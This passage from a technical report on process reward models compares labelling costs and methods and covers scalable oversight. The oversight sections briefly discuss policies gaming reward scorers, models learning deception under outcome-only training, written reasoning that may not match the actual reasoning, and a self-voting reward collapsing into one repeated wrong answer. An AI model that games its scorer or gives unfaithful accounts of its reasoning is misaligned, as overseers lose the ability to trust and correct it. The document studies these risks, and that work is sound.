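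### Choosing a method

The table below is for developers who mainly want right answers. A tool that shows readers where the reasoning fails always needs step judgments, which an ordinary ORM doesn't provide. "Long" has no fixed threshold, but in the 14-subject comparison PRMs fell behind ORMs as solutions got longer, and the longest group contained solutions of 14 or more steps. A judge "can do the task" if it passes an audit on solutions from the target task.

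| Is the answer checkable? | Are solutions long? | Is there a related labelled source? | Can a general judge do the task? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Either | A PRM trained on the borrowed labels, tested against an ORM |
| Yes | No | No | Either | An ORM, or learnable credit assignment if step scores are useful |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Yes | Answer rewards plus step credit from the judge, checked by continuations where possible |
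| Yes | Yes | Either | No | Answer rewards for training, and a generative ORM for choosing solutions |
| No | Either | Either | Yes | The judge, with regular human audits |
| No | Either | Yes | No | Borrowed labels, if they pass an audit |
| No | Either | No | No | New step labels from people who know the task |

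## What borrowed supervision costs, and what it offers where people cannot check

Machines can produce step labels very cheaply. But a developer who borrows labels has to match them to the target task, audit them, and fix the reward if a policy learns to game it. Most of that work takes skilled people's time, which borrowing was supposed to save.

### A cost account

The dollar figures below assume that skilled people cost $100 an hour, a million tokens of model output costs $1, and an hour on one processor costs $0.10. These are round numbers because prices vary by country, profession and model. The figures leave out the small cost of having a model read text.

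At the ten minutes per solution that LSR-Ben's annotators needed, labelling PRM800K's 75,000 solutions again, with one person per solution, would take 12,500 hours.

Using models for the same kind of work costs far less. Zeng and colleagues had a judge model read each of VersaPRM's 84,098 training solutions once, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reading, and got labels for 487,380 steps. Rahman and colleagues had theirs judge 64,000 solutions 16 times each, for just over a million judgments. The table assumes 2,000 tokens per judgment.

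Continuation sampling needs more calls to a model. At the common rate of eight continuations per step, labeling VersaPRM's steps would have taken 3.9 million calls instead of 84,098. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that the Qwen team generated over 17 billion tokens to produce its labels, using both continuation sampling and a judge.

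Formal checking takes very little computation once the solutions exist. Kamoi and colleagues report that Z3 checked all their logic data in under ten minutes and that Isabelle took about three seconds per proof step, without graphics processors.

Published audits are often small. Kim and colleagues checked 50 solutions by hand and agreed with their labelling model on 84% of steps. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for writing software tests, reports 46 corrections from a check of 450 step labels. The table shows the cost of a somewhat larger audit, in which two people each mark 120 solutions.

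| Cost | Example | Work | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | PRM800K, 75,000 solutions | 12,500 hours | $1,250,000 |
| Judge, one pass | VersaPRM, 84,098 solutions | Up to 172 million tokens | Up to $172 |
| Judge, 16 passes | ScalePRM, 64,000 solutions | About 2 billion tokens | $2,000 |
| Sampled continuations plus a judge | Qwen team, 860,000 solutions | Over 17 billion tokens | $17,000 |
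| Formal checking | FoVer, 40,000 steps | 17 processor hours | $2 |
| Mapping | Assumed: one working week | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Audit | 120 solutions, two people | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Repair after reward hacking | Assumed: 100 hours and $5,000 of computing | One repair | $15,000 |

The mapping and repair figures are guesses, and a large training run could cost far more to repeat. But even if model output cost ten times as much, labelling VersaPRM's data would still cost less than auditing it. Most of the cost of borrowing is people's time, so cheaper models will do little to lower the total.

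### When borrowing pays

Let D be the cost of labelling the target task directly, and let F be the cost of making, mapping and auditing borrowed labels. The labels pass the audit with probability s. If they fail, the developer has spent F and still has to pay D. If they pass, the developer should expect some extra repair cost, r, compared with training on direct labels. Only the extra cost counts, because policies also game scorers trained on human labels, as Cheng and colleagues' policy did. The expected cost of trying to borrow is

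F + s × r + (1 − s) × D,

which is less than D exactly when

F/s + r < D.

Borrowing labels is worthwhile when mapping them, auditing them and making the expected repairs cost less than labelling the target task directly, after dividing the upfront costs by the chance that the labels are usable. Both approaches need a final test of the trained scorer, so the cost of that test doesn't affect the comparison.

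Suppose mapping and audit cost $4,000 each and the labels themselves cost $200, so F is $8,200. If the labels have a 50% chance of passing, and borrowing adds a 20% chance of a $15,000 repair, the left side is $16,400 + $3,000 = $19,400. Direct labels cost about $16.70 per solution in the table. Borrowing is therefore cheaper if the target task needs more than about 1,160 directly labelled solutions. PRM800K has far more than that, but newer methods can work with fewer.

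### Training on one per cent of the labels

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025) trained a PRM called ThinkPRM on about 8,000 of PRM800K's labels. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of PRM800K solutions. They kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, and stopped when they had 1,000. They then trained other reasoning models to write similar checks. This training took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, even for a model with 32 billion parameters.

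The comparison models were the same base models trained to output scores directly, using all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than these on ProcessBench. When choosing among sampled solutions outside mathematics, it also led by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. Those tests had only 86 questions and 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems.

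The step labels mattered even though there were so few of them. In a larger experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept 65,000 checks when they required every step verdict to match its label, and 128,000 when they required only the final verdict to match the solution's correctness. The PRM trained on the smaller set was clearly better.

ThinkPRM still borrows a good deal, because QwQ supplied the explanations and the base models could already reason at length. Part of the improvement over those base models came from learning to complete checks, many of which had looped or ended without a verdict before training. The count of 8,000 labels also leaves out solutions for which QwQ never produced a matching check. A developer starting from nothing would have to label some of those too.

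Written checks also cost more to run. Most of ThinkPRM's are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. At 3,000 tokens each, checking the 272,000 solutions from one pass through Rahman and colleagues' training problems would cost about $800. Kamoi and colleagues argue that the computation required limits the usefulness of these PRMs, since a check often takes several times as much as the solution. Still, $800 per pass is much less than a developer would pay experts for tens of thousands of labels.

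At the table's prices, labelling 1,000 solutions directly costs about $16,700. That is less than the $19,400 at which borrowing broke even, so the developer in that example would do better to label the target task. Borrowing labels is less worthwhile when a method needs fewer of them.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Active learning further reduces labeling costs by choosing the most informative solutions to label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* collected the first 5% or so of its dataset without active learning, and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. For the rest, it ranked sampled solutions with the best PRM available at the time and showed labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The paper estimates from smaller experiments that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

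Duan and colleagues choose which solutions to label by the model's uncertainty, which does not require an answer key. Their PRM, ActPRM, has 32 output layers that each score every step. A solution goes to the labeller if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is between 0.05 and 0.95 or the standard deviation of the scores is above 0.005. For example, a step with an average of 0.90 triggers labelling, but one with an average of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.002 does not.

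On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM labelled half and reached an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench, the same as labelling all of them. Labelling the same number chosen at random gave a score 3.3 points lower. The team then applied the method to about 1.06 million new solutions and labelled 563,030, or 47% fewer than the full set. The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 75.0. A language model did the labelling in these experiments, so the savings could differ with human annotators.

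Selecting solutions by uncertainty misses the scorer's confident mistakes. This matters especially for borrowed labels, because a scorer trained on mathematics may be confidently wrong about law. The system in *OPV* (2025) sends human experts the most uncertain solutions, plus a small share on which the verifier's judgments agree, to guard against overconfidence. The method in *Let's Verify Step by Step* finds confident mistakes directly, but only because an answer key shows that the solution is wrong. Developers should not reuse solutions selected in either way as the audit sample.

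### Thirty school subjects and one hospital

Suppose a publisher wants scorers for exam questions in 30 subjects. It will use them only to rank answers, so it will have no policy training to fix. Labelling 1,000 solutions per subject directly would cost about $500,000.

The publisher could instead write one set of judge instructions for $4,000 and adapt it to each subject for $500. With a $4,000 audit, $20 of judge calls and a share of the initial $4,000, F is about $4,650 per subject. If 80% of the subjects pass, F/s is about $5,800, well below the $16,700 for direct labels. The expected total is $240,000, including direct labels for the subjects that fail.

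Audits account for half of that total. The publisher could save money by checking a few subjects and assuming the rest are similar, but this could miss a subject in which the labels fail. If a subject needs fewer than about 350 labelled solutions, direct labelling is cheaper than borrowing.

Suppose a hospital wants a scorer for reasoning about drug doses. Having three specialists mark each of 2,000 solutions would cost $100,000. The hospital will accept borrowed labels that miss at most 2% of errors. To show this with 95% confidence, the labels would have to catch the errors in all of about 150 faulty solutions in an audit. Adding 150 sound solutions to measure false flags brings the cost of the audit to $15,000, and two weeks of mapping bring F to $23,000.

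Even with no repair costs, borrowing would then be worthwhile only if the labels had more than a 23% chance of passing. Labels that miss 1% of errors would have only a 22% chance of getting through 150 cases without a miss. Real labels will probably do much worse, judging by the medical PRM's results on MedPRMBench, so the hospital should pay its specialists to label the task.

### Supervising work that people cannot judge

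Both cases assume that somebody can recognise a bad step. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when there is too much work, or the work is too difficult, for people to judge reliably. Yang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey of training beyond human supervision that evaluators may need a model's help to find any errors when the work is near or beyond expert level.

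*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, made an influential case for process supervision. It argues that process supervision can train models on tasks without usable outcomes. Training a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts would mean waiting thirty years, but people can assess the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast today. The paper also argues that process supervision is safer. A system trained only on measured results learns whatever raises the measurement, including deception if that works. It has less opportunity to learn such behaviour if people understand and approve each step of its reasoning.

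The argument is strongest for tasks like a long tax calculation, which is hard because it has many parts, but a person can check each one. It is weaker when most of the difficulty lies in a single step, such as deciding which legal principle applies, because people who can't judge the whole answer may be unable to judge that step either. People who check one step at a time can also miss what was left out.

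Another objection is that a model's written steps may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Approving every step then gives less protection than it seems to, especially if training has rewarded steps for looking good. Process supervision still helps if the written argument is itself sound, as a proof can be. It helps much less when people have to trust the model's account of its motives or what it has left out.

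### From easy problems to hard ones

A scorer trained on problems that people can judge might also be able to judge harder ones that they can't. Zhiqing Sun and co-authors tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained scorers on the three easier levels of the MATH dataset, then used them to choose solutions and train policies on the two harder levels. With human supervision only on easy problems, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on 500 test problems when a scorer chose among 1,024 solutions. These problems are all easy for current models, but the experiment showed that a scorer could be useful on problems harder than those its labels covered.

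Later work further supports the idea. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's advantage over ordinary PRMs came mainly from harder problems, perhaps because writing out a check lets it do more work on them. FoVer also tests the idea, because its training proofs came from school-level word problems, while ProcessBench includes problems up to olympiad level. The table shows how often Kamoi and colleagues' PRMs scored a correct step above an incorrect one, before and after training. For comparison, the last two columns give F1 scores that Duan and colleagues list for a PRM trained on PRM800K and for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model used as a judge.

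| Problems in ProcessBench | FoVer ranking, Llama | FoVer ranking, Qwen | PRM800K, F1 | QwQ-32B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School (GSM8K) | 70.0% → 81.2% | 75.5% → 86.6% | 68.3 | 87.1 |
| Competition (MATH) | 67.4% → 76.4% | 78.2% → 88.0% | 62.6 | 83.4 |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 68.3% → 75.5% | 76.2% → 84.0% | 50.7 | 78.7 |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 63.9% → 76.3% | 73.6% → 84.5% | 44.3 | 77.1 |

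FoVer's gains were about as large on Omni-MATH as on school problems. The PRM800K scorer, whose labels come from MATH, lost 18 F1 points between MATH and Omni-MATH, while QwQ lost only six. The two measures are not directly comparable, since F1 also depends on where a scorer sets its cut-off. Together, the results suggest that a scorer may still rank steps fairly well on hard problems even when its verdicts are unreliable. A developer could use it to choose between solutions but should be more cautious about using it to certify that a solution is correct.

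In all these tests, the researchers could measure success only because somebody had already solved or marked the hard problems. A scorer that does well on olympiad questions might also do well on problems no person can check, but these experiments can't show that.

### When nobody can do the audit

Borrowed labels are most attractive for tasks where people can't make their own, but people can't check the borrowed labels on those tasks either. The break-even rule isn't useful there, because nobody can estimate s and reliable direct labels aren't available at any price.

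An audit by people who lack the expertise to check the solutions can be worse than no audit. Suppose 100 solutions each contain an error, and 40 of the errors are too subtle for either the auditors or the labels to catch. The auditors find the other 60, and the labels catch 57 of those. The auditors would conclude that the labels miss 5% of errors, when the true rate is 43%. Hiring more auditors with the same training would make the misleading figure look more certain.

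One reply is to audit the labels at every level of difficulty that people can still check and see how the share of missed errors changes. If the labels miss 5% of errors on easy problems, 10% on harder ones and 20% on the hardest, nobody should use them on problems harder than those. A steady share is more encouraging, but a new kind of error could still appear on problems just too hard for people to check.

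Experts can also plant errors. Someone who changes one line of a sound argument knows where the flaw is, even if they could not have found it unaided. Planted errors therefore let auditors test labels slightly beyond their own ability. But this method requires a solution that everyone already trusts, and people can plant only the errors they think of.

Formal proof is the best option where it applies, because a proof checker can verify an argument even if people can't follow it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they wanted to prove.

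Another proposal is to use agreement among a model's own answers when no answer key exists. Rahman and colleagues treated the most common of 16 answers as correct and rewarded the model for matching it. At first, training went about as well as with a real answer key, but it collapsed after 150 updates because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Rewarding the model for confidence in its own output failed in a similar way. Voting had worked much better for labelling a fixed set of solutions in advance, where the model being trained could not influence the votes.

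Yang and colleagues describe the same danger on a larger scale. They sort training methods into levels, from L0, where people judge every output, to L4, where models develop their own tasks, environments and rewards together. A scorer trained on borrowed human labels is at L1 because it reuses human judgments. At higher levels, the policy and its evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard gets worse. The survey still assigns independent audits to people, but leaves open how they would audit tasks beyond their understanding.

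Models may be able to help with those audits by pointing out suspicious steps and explaining why they might be wrong, since people often find it easier to confirm a specific error than to search for one. But an assistant that shares the scorer's blind spots will miss the same errors, and a persuasive one may talk an auditor out of a correct objection. Researchers can measure both effects by comparing the marks of non-specialists who use the assistant with those of specialists, which again requires problems that specialists can mark.
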